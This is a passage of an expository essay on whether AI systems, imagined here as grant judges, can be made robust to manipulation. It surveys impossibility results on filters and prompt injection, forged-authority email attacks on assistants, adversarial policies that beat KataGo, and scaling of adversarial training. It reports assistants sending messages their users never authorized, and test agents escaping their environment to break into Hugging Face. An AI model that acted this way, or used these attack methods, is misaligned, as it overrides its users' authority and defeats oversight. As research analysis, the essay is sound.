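A filter that wrongly blocks 1% of innocent prompts will therefore catch only about 1% of the hidden requests. It could catch them all by blocking every prompt, but then nobody could use the model.

The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which cryptographers believe but haven't proved, and that innocent prompts are varied enough for a harmful one to hide among them. It also assumes that the filter runs much faster than the model and can learn about the model only by sending it prompts. Ball and colleagues think the difference in speed is realistic, because a developer who had a trustworthy filter as powerful as the model could use the filter in place of the model.

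The most doubtful assumption concerns the model. The theorem shows that there exists a model no fast filter can protect, but the one in the proof is designed to recover hidden requests and obey them. Ball and colleagues concede that it is contrived, but reply that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often become real ones, and cite the theft of over $60 million from Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network, in 2016. More direct evidence comes from an October 2025 experiment, described in Quanta Magazine, in which researchers disguised forbidden requests so that the models behind Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok could decode them but the filters could not. The disguise was far simpler than a time-lock puzzle, so a somewhat better filter would presumably have caught it. Still, these commercial products had the difference in power between model and filter that the theorem depends on.

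Ball and colleagues extend the result to filters more powerful than the model, which can still fail if the model shares a secret with the attacker. It might share one if someone had planted an undetectable backdoor of the kind cryptographers have studied. Ball and colleagues also construct a case in which nobody can efficiently recognize a harmful answer by examining it, because the harm appears only when someone acts on it. This is a problem for Goertzel's proposal to have separate tools check a model's answers before release, at least if he meant the tools to catch every kind of harm.

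From these results, Ball and colleagues conclude that an AI's intelligence can't be separated from its judgment, so a developer can't make a powerful model safe by attaching a weaker filter. This partly supports the optimists, because the theorem about fast filters doesn't apply to a judge that reads each application with its full ability. The theorem is a problem for a funder that wants to save money by having a cheap program screen applications for tricks before the expensive judge reads them. But nobody has proved that a model with judgment built in would be safe.

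### Whether anyone can prevent prompt injection

In July 2026, Schneier welcomed some good test results for a new model in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier on Security), and added, "We know that preventing prompt injection is impossible in the general case." This claim was stronger than the one in *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, which said in January that general safeguards were impossible with today's language models but did not rule them out for future ones. Schneier linked to a paper without naming it. A reader objected that the paper was really about jailbreaks, and that other architectures might not have the problem.

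That description fits Vassilev's *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025), though it would also fit the paper by Ball and colleagues. Both papers are mainly about users who try to get forbidden material out of a model, so the reader is right that neither directly settles whether a model can ignore commands planted in a document. The reader's case is weaker on architecture. Ball and colleagues' result requires only that the filter have less computing power than the model, whatever the model's architecture. Vassilev, who works at the American standards agency NIST, says that his theorem covers every kind of AI system, including types that don't exist yet.

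Vassilev's theorem adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which says that any fixed set of mathematical rules leaves some truths unproved. His proof concerns statements of the form "every program that outputs this prompt is longer than n bits." Suppose a checker could prove such a statement for some forbidden prompt with n equal to a million. Then someone could write a short program that searches through all possible proofs until it finds a proof of such a statement, then prints the prompt. Writing the number one million takes only 20 bits, so the program would be far shorter than a million bits, which contradicts the statement that was proved. Therefore no reliable checker can prove these statements once n is large enough, even though many of them are true.

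Vassilev concludes that some harmful prompts will get past any set of guardrails. But the unprovable statement is about the length of programs, and blocking a prompt doesn't require knowing the length of any program. A system that refuses every prompt is completely safe, and so is one that answers only ten approved questions. Any valid proof that defence is impossible must therefore take usefulness into account, and this one doesn't. Vassilev's argument seems a poor basis for Schneier's claim.

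Three papers from 2026 address prompt injection more directly. *The Defense Trilemma* (2026) considers a wrapper that rewrites each prompt before the model sees it, and shows that the wrapper can't keep every output below a danger limit if it leaves safe prompts alone and treats similar prompts similarly. For example, prompts might lie along a line, with a danger score that rises steadily until it crosses the limit. The wrapper changes nothing on the safe side. Because it can't make sudden jumps, it also has to leave the prompt exactly at the limit unchanged, so that prompt gets through. Under further conditions, so do some prompts beyond the limit. The theorem doesn't cover systems that can reject a prompt, since rejection is a sudden jump, and rejecting is the obvious thing for a grant office to do. Real text is also made of separate words, so there may be no prompt exactly at the limit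 that someone could type.

*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) formalises the worry that commands and data share a channel. It proves that, under two assumptions that rule out unusual model weights, no defence operating only inside that channel can guarantee that the model obeys text solely because of its meaning. The reader's point about architecture holds here, because the theorem doesn't cover a model that represents commands separately.

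The argument in Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) applies to any architecture. Suppose an email asks an AI assistant to pay a travel refund and states that the head of department has approved it. In one possible world this is true, and in another a thief made it up. If the assistant sees the same things in both worlds, it must pay with the same probability, a, in both. It wrongly refuses with probability 1 − a in the first world and wrongly pays with probability a in the second. These probabilities add up to 1, so any change that reduces one error increases the other by the same amount. The proof doesn't depend on how the assistant works, so it also applies to a human clerk with the same email.

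The assistant can tell the two worlds apart if it learns something that differs between them. It could ask its user, check a cryptographic signature or look up the approval in the department's records. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that attackers can invent endless stories and that each method of checking covers only some of them. This makes the problem the same as that of the consistent lie in a grant application. Their argument doesn't prove that an indistinguishable pair of worlds always exists, since that depends on what the assistant can verify.

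Their experiments show how far current systems are from this limit. An attacking AI wrote emails to an assistant, built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose user had not authorized it to send anything. Given three separate runs of up to 15 attempts each, the attacker got the assistant to send a message in 96.7% of cases, compared with 0.67% for unrefined emails. Many of the successful emails contained a forged message from the user, which the assistant treated as the user's own instruction even though its only evidence was a stranger's email. A better model could avoid this reasoning mistake. Extra information also helped in another test, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out 29.9% of requests that went beyond what its user had delegated, but only 7.0% when it could see a history of legitimate requests. For GPT-5.4 the drop was smaller, from 36.2% to 24.5%.

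Training a model to resist ordinary prompt injection did not help in these cases. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian compared an open model from Meta with a version trained to resist prompt injection. Neither sent anything in response to 4,300 ordinary injections. But when an email claimed authority the user had never granted, the original model wrongly sent a reply 54% of the time and the specially trained one did so 88% of the time.

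Schneier's claim is therefore right about a system that has to act on statements it can't check, and probably right about models that mix commands with data. But nobody has shown that every possible AI must sometimes obey a command hidden in a document it was only supposed to assess.

### Imperfect defences

These theorems rule out guaranteed protection, but useful defences are still possible. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* claims only that perfect prevention is impossible. It recommends several layers of protection and, like David C, limits on the damage. For example, a funder might cap the size of any award its AI can make alone. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian likewise write that their argument "does not mean defenses are futile." After his remark about impossibility, Schneier said that developers are getting much better at blocking specific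 attacks. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that no attacks succeeded in 129 browser scenarios.

Suppose 1,000 applicants each say that a hospital has promised them samples, and 50 of them are lying. A judge that believes everyone makes 50 mistakes, and one that believes nobody makes 950. If the funder phones the hospitals and this exposes nine lies out of ten, 5 mistakes remain. Most funders would be happy with that, but the number of liars depends on how rewarding lying is. If better forgeries lead half of the applicants to lie, the same phone calls leave 50 mistakes, so a defence that is good enough one year may not be good enough the next.

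Cryptography is also imperfect. Each guess at a 128-bit key has about a 3 in 10^39 chance of being right. Nobody worries about this, because even an enormous number of guesses would almost certainly fail. An impossibility theorem for language models shows that the corresponding chance is above zero, but it could be one in a billion or one in two. Nobody yet knows how to calculate it for a real AI judge, so a funder has to estimate it by having skilled people attack the judge.

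## Whether a vulnerable period can be skipped

Nobody can calculate how easily an AI judge will fall for a trick, so a funder might prefer to wait and rely on AI only once it has become hard to manipulate. FAR.AI's *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* considers a similar question, whether researchers will solve robustness before transformative AI arrives. Transformative AI means AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The paper's subjective estimates, made in March 2023, were a 20% chance of a solution before then, a 45% chance of a solution only afterwards, and a 35% chance that nobody ever finds one.

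The estimates use a low bar for solving robustness, which is that attackers could not in practice exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe. Robustness would still count as solved if attackers could trick an AI into giving them 10% more in a trade, or briefly divert most of its resources, as long as they did no permanent damage and eventually ran out of tricks. Even by this standard, the estimates imply an 80% chance that transformative AI will be exploitable when it arrives.

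FAR.AI based the 20% on hope for a sudden insight, or for gradual progress alongside capability. It thought this more plausible if transformative AI was still decades away, because the previous decade of work on robustness had achieved little. It based the 45% on the expectation that people would work much harder on robustness once much of the world economy depended on vulnerable AI. Spending on robustness might then rival a country's defence budget, and AI could do some of the research. It based the 35% on the tendency of advances in machine learning to help both attackers and defenders, which might mean the balance between them never changes.

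The vulnerable period has already begun at the grant office, even without transformative AI, because CRANE has let an AI reject proposals. It is therefore too late to skip the period entirely, but people can still affect how long it lasts and how much they entrust to AI during it.

Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, later became more hopeful about part of the problem. A September 2025 episode of the Cognitive Revolution podcast, *Full-Stack AI Safety*, presented him as cautiously optimistic about using several layers of defence. His *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks*, two months later, were gloomier (Gleave, 2025). Universal jailbreaks, which work on many kinds of forbidden request, had reached a 100% attack success rate on frontier models within a week of testing, and he argued that the world was only as safe as its least safe model.

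By 2026 Gleave had become more optimistic. He had spent much of his career arguing that attackers had the advantage, but he said in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that defenders now seemed to have it in one area, stopping language models from giving detailed help with harmful requests. An attack on an image classifier only has to change one label, whereas an attacker who wants detailed help with a weapon has to keep the model cooperating for thousands of tokens without the model or any program monitoring it detecting the purpose. Gleave still thought that a state willing to put in enough work could probably get through.

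His reasoning doesn't apply well to a judge. The dishonest applicant needs only a score of eight instead of six, not thousands of tokens of cooperation. That is closer to changing the label on a photograph, and the monitoring program's only evidence would be a slightly generous review.

### Weak helpers

FAR.AI compared the period before a powerful AI becomes robust to a childhood, when somebody has to protect it. FAR.AI thought that protecting it from outsiders would be challenging but solvable, and worried more about "helpers", the other AI systems that developers use to train and check it.

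Suppose a developer wants to train a grant judge on a million practice assessments. Experts can't grade that many, so they grade a few thousand, and the developer trains a smaller helper model to predict their grades. The helper then grades the rest, and the training process adjusts the judge to earn higher grades. If the helper slightly overrates assessments that mention statistics, the judge will learn to mention statistics whether or not they matter. This can happen without a bad actor because training favors whatever the helper grades highly, even when those grades are mistaken. An applicant who later discovers the judge's bias toward statistics can exploit it.

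FAR.AI gives several reasons to take this seriously. The methods that find a network's weak points are often much simpler than the network. In Go, a beginner program learned to beat a far stronger one with a tiny fraction of the training the stronger one had. Helpers trained on human ratings have given high marks to gibberish, so developers penalize the main model for straying too far from where it started. People make poor helpers too. One training process produced a robot that only appeared to grasp an object, which fooled the humans grading it.

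The danger depends on how the developer uses the helper. FAR.AI rated the risk as high when the main system trains on the helper's grades. It rated the risk as low to medium when a system is trained to imitate human examples, though such a system can't become much better than the people it copies. It gave the same rating to a helper that only inspects the finished system. But a developer that has spent a lot of money on a system will probably adjust the training and try again after a failed inspection rather than scrap the system. If each inspection has a 10% chance of wrongly passing a bad system, and the chances are independent, a bad system has a 41% chance (1 − 0.9^5) of passing at least one of five inspections.

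A developer could work with imperfect helpers by using several very different ones and treating an objection from any of them as a warning. It could also retrain the main system from an earlier stage whenever the helper improves. The helper then doesn't have to resist every trick the first time, as long as the same trick doesn't keep working. FAR.AI was more excited about this approach than about trying to make every component robust, though it said the idea needed more work.

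### Why attackers may gain first

Even if defenders eventually win, better AI may help attackers first. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) models what happens when both sides of a conflict invest more, using a ground invasion and a search for software flaws as examples. In both models, extra investment favours the attacker when investment is low and the defender when it is high, a pattern the paper calls offensive-then-defensive scaling.

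The software model counts the flaws that an attacker has found and the defender has not. Suppose a system has N flaws, and the two sides search independently. The attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D. The defender will have missed a fraction (N − D)/N of the attacker's finds, so the expected number of flaws that only the attacker holds is

A × (N − D)/N.

If the two sides are equally good at searching, and each finds any particular flaw with probability p, then A and D are both Np on average. The expected number becomes

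N p (1 − p).

For a system with ten flaws, this gives:

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Flaws only the attacker holds, on average | Chance that the attacker holds at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 61% |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 94% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 9% |

When p is 0.1, the attacker finds about one flaw and the defender usually misses it. When p is 0.5, the attacker finds five and the defender misses half of them. When p is 0.99, the attacker finds nearly everything, but so does the defender. If better AI raises p for both sides, the danger therefore grows until each can find half of the flaws, then falls.

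The rise depends on the two sides finding different flaws. If both used the same AI tool and it always found the same flaws, the attacker would never know of one that the defender had missed. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that the flaws found by highly optimized tools might overlap more than those found by human searchers, which would help the defender.

The rise also depends on both sides improving together. Suppose defenders get the best AI first and find 90% of the flaws while attackers can find only 10%. Of 10 flaws, attackers then hold an average of 10 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1 that defenders have missed. If attackers later reach 90% and defenders have moved on to 99%, the number is still only about 0.1, so the dangerous middle stage never happens. OpenAI reports that its co-founder Greg Brockman has described a similar, limited "defenders window", in which frontier AI can help strengthen critical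 systems before powerful attacking tools become widespread. In the model, this head start is the best hope for skipping the worst of the vulnerable period, but defenders have to use it, and Gleave had heard of hospitals taking more than a year to update their operating systems.

The later fall depends on the number of flaws staying fixed and on the defender fixing each flaw as soon as it finds it. Suppose the defender has fixed only a fraction f of the flaws it knows about. The attacker can then use

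N p (1 − f p)

flaws on average. With ten flaws, p at 0.99 and half of the known flaws fixed, this comes to 5 instead of 0.1. In fact, if f is one half or less, the number never falls as p rises, so better searching always helps the attacker.

New flaws can have the same effect. Suppose the funder replaces its judge every year, and each new model has ten new flaws. If attackers search on the day of release and find each flaw with probability p = 0.99, they will have about 9.9 usable flaws until the funder searches a month later. This will happen every year. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect defenders to win decisively only if they can find a large majority of flaws faster than new ones appear.

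All of this is harder to apply to an AI judge than to ordinary software. A programmer who finds a software flaw can usually fix it, but developers have known about prompt injection for years and still can't remove it. The flaws may also be endless, since an applicant can always invent another believable story. Garfinkel and Dafoe did not claim that their model covers this kind of manipulation, because they left attacks that trick people, such as phishing, for future work.

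Their model of missile attacks on a ship may be a better guide. Each defensive missile has some chance of missing, and the defender probably can't launch enough of them to block every path. If both sides fire twice as many, twice as many get through. Likewise, suppose a funder's check catches 90% of dishonest applications. If the funder receives 100 of them, 10 get past. If AI helps cheats write 1,000 and helps the funder check them all at the same catch rate, 100 get past. In this model, that number doesn't fall at any later stage.

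A short vulnerable period can still do permanent harm. *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* makes this point about wars of conquest. If an invader wipes out a people, they gain nothing when it later loses its advantage, and an invader that expects to lose its advantage has reason to strike quickly. A court can't give back the years someone spent in prison, though a funder can often stop paying for a worthless project.

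### Ways around it

A developer could isolate the AI until it is robust. FAR.AI's most extreme version is to train it on a network with no outside connection, and a milder one is to let only a few approved people use it. This could protect an AI during development, but a grant judge has to read what strangers send it. An isolated AI can also break out. In 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Gleave pointed out that Hugging Face noticed before OpenAI did. A developer also can't completely isolate a helper from the system the helper has to grade, though the developer can hide information about the helper.

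The funder could instead limit the judge's authority, for example by letting it award only small grants. This works at first, but people give a system more authority when it performs well, and they mostly see its performance on ordinary cases. Suppose the judge can award up to £10,000 and a well-prepared attack works 5% of the time, so each attack costs the funder £500 on average. The judge agrees with the experts all year, so the funder doubles the limit. After five such years, the limit is £320,000 and each attack costs £16,000 on average, although the judge is no easier to fool. The larger prize will probably attract more attackers too.

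A stricter funder would extend the judge's authority only after testing how well it resists manipulation. If n independent attacks all fail, testers can be 95% confident that the attack success rate is below about 3/n. To show that it is below 0.001%, they would need about 300,000 failed attacks in a row. Even then, they would have learned only about the kinds of attack they tried. People outside the funder may know better ones, and they have good reason to save them until the judge controls something worth stealing. Some weaknesses will therefore probably stay hidden until people rely on the judge, which is when they do the most harm.

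Another option is to filter the applications before the judge sees them. A filter weaker than the judge can miss requests that the judge understands, as Ball and colleagues showed. A filter as capable as the attacker should do better, because it can predict a text's effect on the judge equally well. But it also has to decide whether the text deserves that effect. Suppose an applicant writes 100 honest versions of an application and scores them with a private copy of the judge. The scores average 6, with a standard deviation of 0.5. If they follow a bell curve, the best version will get about 7.25, and he submits that one. It contains no lies or commands, and another applicant might have written it by chance. The filter receives only this version, with no evidence of the other 99.

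For chatbots, Gleave suggests looking at an account's whole history, which can make a doubtful request much easier to interpret. A funder could do something similar with regular applicants, but not with first-time applicants. The filter is also another helper, and an attacker can search it for weak points.

A developer might try to skip the vulnerable period by releasing only an AI so capable that it is also robust. FAR.AI discusses a version in which the developer builds an AI more capable than the job requires, then trades some of that capability for robustness. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) gives some reason to think that making a model more robust can take little extra computing power. In its case study, language models trained to spot spam went through adversarial training until an automated attack, allowed 128 rounds of refinement, succeeded at most 10% of the time. This took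 about 0.3% as much computing power as the original training for the smallest model, and 0.03% for the largest. But spotting spam is much simpler than judging research, and an attacker who succeeds 10% of the time would still be a serious problem for a funder.

The jump would also not solve the helper problem, because the developer would have to use weaker systems to train the strong one. Everyone else would have to wait, but funders with too many applications have a reason to use whatever AI exists now, and they can download an open model if a careful developer won't sell them one. If FAR.AI's 35% case is right, nobody can build the system they would be waiting for.

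### Advancing by agreed limits

AI companies could also agree to advance in steps and stop at each one until their safeguards catch up. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people." The proposal, by Brockman and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, would require companies to have safeguards in place before each step up, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

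Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that each company would promise not to cross a capability limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested basing such limits partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before its later training. If a model typically gives the correct next token a probability of 1/8, it is as uncertain as someone choosing among eight equally likely tokens, so its perplexity is 8 and its loss is the logarithm of 8.

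Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea on 4 December and published his company's own loss figures. But he objected that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, a later stage of training where models learn to write code and solve science problems, among other things. A company could stay within a limit on loss and still make its models much more capable through this later training. Kaplan still considered loss an excellent research tool, such as for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining.

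Loss is also a weak guide to how easily a model can be manipulated, because it is an average over ordinary text. Two models with the same loss could differ greatly in robustness if only one had gone through adversarial training. The proposed milestone is more relevant, since better monitoring might expose a manipulated judge. But a company could understand its model well enough to explain why a trick worked and still be unable to stop new ones.

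Stopping at a limit could also prolong the vulnerable period. In the model with ten flaws, a pause when each side can find half of them leaves attackers with 2.5 flaws, the most at any point on the curve. The pause helps only if defenders use the time to find and fix more flaws while attackers make less progress. And a limit on the most capable systems wouldn't stop a funder from relying on a weaker one. The models Yusuf tested on British grant applications were so small that such a limit probably wouldn't affect them.

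Companies also have to keep the agreement. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a growing view among AI developers that progress might soon have to slow, but that no company could risk slowing down alone. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition asking the American government to support an international framework for slowing AI development. As an example of how little companies trust each other, Gleave described a proposal at a FAR.AI workshop that developers notify one another before training models whose reasoning people can't read. The proposal met resistance over intellectual property, even though developers would not have had to reveal any methods. He thought common safety standards, rewarded with access to each other's markets, were more plausible between America and China than a mutual pause.

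A law could reduce the need for companies to trust each other. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses legislation that Amodei has proposed, including independent testing, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and outside evaluators with the same kind of access as employees. These evaluators could attack a judge before release, knowing its design much better than most criminals would. This would make the test more demanding, but it would still find only the weaknesses that the evaluators thought to look for.

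### What happened to cryptography

FAR.AI's main historical precedent for expecting defenders to win eventually was cryptography. For a long time, nobody could make a cipher that withstood serious attack. In the Second World War, the Allies and Germany each read many of the other's secret messages. Attackers broke the 1975 Data Encryption Standard in 1999, mostly because its keys were too short. Its successor, the Advanced Encryption Standard of 2001, had survived more than two decades of scrutiny when FAR.AI wrote.

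Modern ciphers favour the defender because each extra bit in a key doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try, while barely increasing the owner's work. A 128-bit key has about 5 × 10^21 times as many possibilities as the old standard's 56-bit key. This advantage lasts only as long as nobody finds a shortcut that avoids trying the keys. For most ciphers, the evidence that no shortcut exists is that experts have looked for one and failed.

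An AI that searches better than human experts might find a shortcut that they missed. Suppose it found a method that reduced the effective strength of a 128-bit key to 64 bits. The attacker would then need 2^64 steps instead of 2^128, a reduction by a factor of about 18 billion billion.

This possibility limits FAR.AI's analogy. Years of failed attacks show that the people who tried couldn't find a shortcut, but are weaker evidence that a more capable AI couldn't find one. Similarly, a funder whose judge has withstood every human attacker would have weaker evidence that it can withstand attackers with better AI.

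If defenders found the shortcut first and had a replacement cipher ready, they could switch to it before attackers learned of the weakness, much as in the defenders' window Brockman describes.

Cryptography never skipped its vulnerable period, though. Armies relied on ciphers that their enemies could read, and the Data Encryption Standard was 24 years old when it was broken. Defenders gained the advantage only after they found a method, using longer keys, that made an attacker's work grow much faster than their own. Nobody has found an equivalent for AI judges, and a funder that discovered a serious weakness in its judge would have no newer standard to switch to.

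## Experiments on whether stronger systems are harder to exploit

If making an AI more capable worked like adding bits to an encryption key, each improvement would increase an attacker's work much faster than the developer's. Researchers can test this by attacking systems of different strengths and recording how much effort each success takes. Some of the clearest results come from Go, a board game in which two players take turns placing stones to fence off territory and capture enemy stones by surrounding them. Computers overtook the best human players in 2016. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* argues that weaknesses should be hard to find in Go programs because they are built mainly to hold out against an opponent.

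### A weak player that beats a superhuman one

KataGo, the strongest Go program that anyone can download, learned by playing against itself. Its neural network proposes moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then explores how the game might continue. KataGo plays better when it searches more positions before each move. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program solely to beat KataGo.

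This attacker played against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of against itself, and it learned only from its own moves. It looked ahead by using KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could run that network on any position but couldn't see the numbers inside, so it had less access than anyone who downloads the program. An untrained attacker would have lost every game to the finished KataGo, so it first trained against an early version and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win.

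The first attacker got KataGo to end play too early, exploiting a technicality in how computers score the game. Training it took only 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo, but it lost all 1,000 games against a version of KataGo patched with one hand-written rule. Wang and colleagues then trained an attacker against the patched program and got a very different attack, in which KataGo builds a large ring of stones and the attacker slowly surrounds and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

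Training the second attacker took 14% as much compute as training KataGo. The attacker won 97% of 1,000 games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than any human. When KataGo searched ten million positions per move, the attacker won 72% of 50 games. With so few games, the true rate could be anywhere from about 58% to 83%, which is still a majority. The attacker's win rate fell by only about a quarter, even though KataGo was searching about 2,400 times as many positions and taking over an hour per move on high-end home hardware.

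Yet the attacker is bad at Go, and human amateurs beat it. Tony Wang, one of the researchers, won two games listed on the team's page *Human games* by 65.5 and 36.5 points. The attacker was at a disadvantage because it predicted his moves as though he were KataGo, but the team thinks it would have lost anyway. Letting the attacker search further ahead didn't help it against KataGo, so it doesn't seem to win by calculating better than its opponent. It only had to find moves that work against KataGo, much as an applicant who knows little science might learn what one judge overrates.

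People can use the trick too. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) describes how Kellin Pelrine, an amateur player on the team, learned it by studying the attacker and then beat KataGo unaided. On a public Go server, he won more than 90% of his games against a KataGo program that the team did not run, and he also won after giving it a nine-stone head start. The attacker occasionally beat two other superhuman programs that it had never trained on, winning 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, so an attack developed on one system can work on another.

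In the discussion under *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, KataGo's developer, David Wu, suggested why such a strong program could miss something an amateur can learn. He guessed that the network judges whether stones are safe by passing simple counts from each stone to its neighbours. This shortcut would work in more than 99.9% of cases, and large rings are so rare in ordinary play that training did little to push the network towards a better method. Wu was more than 70% confident that this explanation was roughly right. If it is, KataGo is a real example of the flaw in the invented grant judge, which agrees with the experts on 10,000 past applications but will fund any application containing a certain sentence. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019 and, as far as the researchers know, nobody had exploited the flaw before.

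### Attempts to repair KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's training began to include practice games that started with rings on the board. These made up 0.08% of the games at first and a few tenths of a percent later. By May 2023, the old attacker won none of 50 games against the repaired network, even when KataGo searched only 32 positions per move. Wang and colleagues then trained their attacker further against repaired networks. It still used rings, in a slightly different way, and won 47% of 400 games in which KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move.

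In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues sought a Go program that would never lose through a blunder no human would make, and that nobody could beat without using a great deal of computing power on a new attacker. They attacked later versions of KataGo, which had been trained on many more ring positions, and then tried two defences of their own.

In one experiment, researchers trained KataGo against the current attacker until its results stopped improving, then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo, and repeated this nine times. The final KataGo lost only a few percent of its games to the attackers it had trained against. But the last attacker, which it had not yet trained against, won 42% of games even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move. A separate attacker, which had not trained against any of the intermediate versions, won 81%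 of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move. It was trained with less than 5% of the defender's training compute. Its win rate fell to 4% when KataGo searched 4,096 positions, so the repeated training did make KataGo harder to exploit.

The other defence used a different type of network. KataGo's network is convolutional, so it builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, and Wu had suspected that this was part of the problem. Tseng and colleagues trained a new Go program on a transformer, the type of network behind language models, which can relate distant points directly. The program reached the level of top human players, but a retrained attacker still beat it 78% of the time. The original attacker won 2.5% of games against it without any retraining. This makes the convolutional design an unlikely cause, and Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play instead. A program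 that only plays against itself may never find its own weaknesses.

The table gives the win rates of attackers trained or retrained against each defended program. The 27% figure comes from the team's page *Adversarial policies in Go*.

| Defended program | Positions searched per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
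| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer program | 65,536 | 78% |

All of these attacks used rings. They look like minor variations to a human, and none is much harder to defend against than the others, but a defence that KataGo learned against one did not reliably work against the next. Tseng and colleagues also found an attack that doesn't use rings, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason. This attack beat the December 2023 version in 91% of games at 512 positions of search.

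Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, combined convolutional and transformer layers in one network. Across 24 games supplied by Wang and colleagues, the original attack's chance of success fell from 70% to 24%. The mixed network also played better, winning 61% of games against a set of KataGo models, compared with 54% for a purely convolutional network. Here capability and robustness improved together. But the test used games from the original attacker. KataGo's repaired networks had also learned to beat that attacker, and a retrained attacker then beat them.

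In the arms race, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them. Tseng and colleagues think a Go program might become fully robust if it could train on a large and varied enough collection of attacks. They also suggest letting the defender keep learning while someone is probing it, since all their attackers practised on a copy that never changed. A funder could similarly update its judge often, provided applicants can't get hold of each new version.

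These experiments show that capability does not always bring robustness. KataGo was far above human level, yet it lost to a program that amateurs can beat, in a game with fixed rules where the attacker could make only legal moves. The experiments don't show whether a more general intelligence would have the same trouble. A novice can learn to avoid the ring attack from an explanation of a few sentences. KataGo can't read that explanation, but a language model could, and it might recognize the next variation as the same trick. But a language model also has to handle every possible text, which gives an attacker far more options than a Go board does.

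### Larger language models

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, tested whether larger language models are harder to attack. They used two families of open models, Pythia (about 8 million to 12 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (half a billion to 14 billion). Parameters are the numbers in a model that training adjusts. In six of the seven tasks, the model had to choose between two verdicts, such as whether an email was spam or whether a film review was positive, which is closer to a grant judge's work than a chatbot's. The attacks added a short string of tokens to the text, and the stronger ones refined the string step by step. An attack counted as a success only if the model had judged the original text correctly.

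Larger models without special training were sometimes more robust than smaller ones and sometimes not. On film reviews, the main attack fooled the smallest Pythia model almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. In a third task, the model had to decide whether the first of two words was longer. The largest Pythia model got 96% of ordinary cases right, compared with 88% for the smallest, but was no more robust.

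The models in each family were built in much the same way, so comparing them isolates the effect of size better than comparing released frontier models would. The results are probably mixed because larger models are better at learning what their training rewards, but ordinary training contains few strings designed to mislead them. The seventh task, which tested whether chat versions of Qwen2.5 would refuse harmful requests, fits this explanation. Each larger model resisted better than the next smaller one, and Howe and colleagues think this is because those versions had already gone through safety training.

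They then trained the two-verdict models adversarially. In each round they made 200 new attacks against the current model, added them to a pool, and trained the model on a mixture of attacked and ordinary texts. Five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20% on several tasks, and with more rounds it fell below 5% for models of every size.

Larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training to reach the same robustness, so they learned more from each example. But each example also takes more computing power, because a larger model does more arithmetic on every word. For example, a model ten times the size of another that needs a third as many examples would still use more than three times as much computing power. In the experiments, the larger models always needed more computing power in total.

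Size helped most when the attack differed only slightly from the one used in training. The models had trained on attack strings at the end of a text. Large models also resisted strings placed nine-tenths of the way through, while small ones improved slowly or not at all. No model reliably resisted strings at the beginning. The rings in Go produced a similar result, though here the larger models generalized further.

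### Who gains when both sides spend more

Howe and colleagues used the same experiments to project the contest between attackers and defenders. For a model of a given size, let D be the computing power spent on adversarial training and A the computing power an attacker needs to succeed 2% of the time. On a graph with logarithmic scales, their results roughly follow a straight line, which means that

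A = k × D^s,

where k and s are constants. If s were 1, doubling the defence would double the cost of attack. On the spam task, s was below 1 for every size of model. Suppose it is one half. A defender who spends four times as much then forces the attacker to spend only twice as much, so if both sides quadruple their budgets, the attacker gains.

But the defender's position improves as models grow, because attacking a larger model takes more compute even when the defender uses the same amount. If that continues, attacking a large enough model will eventually take more compute than defending it. Howe and colleagues therefore expect attackers to keep their advantage at the sizes they tested, but think defenders might gain it in the long run.

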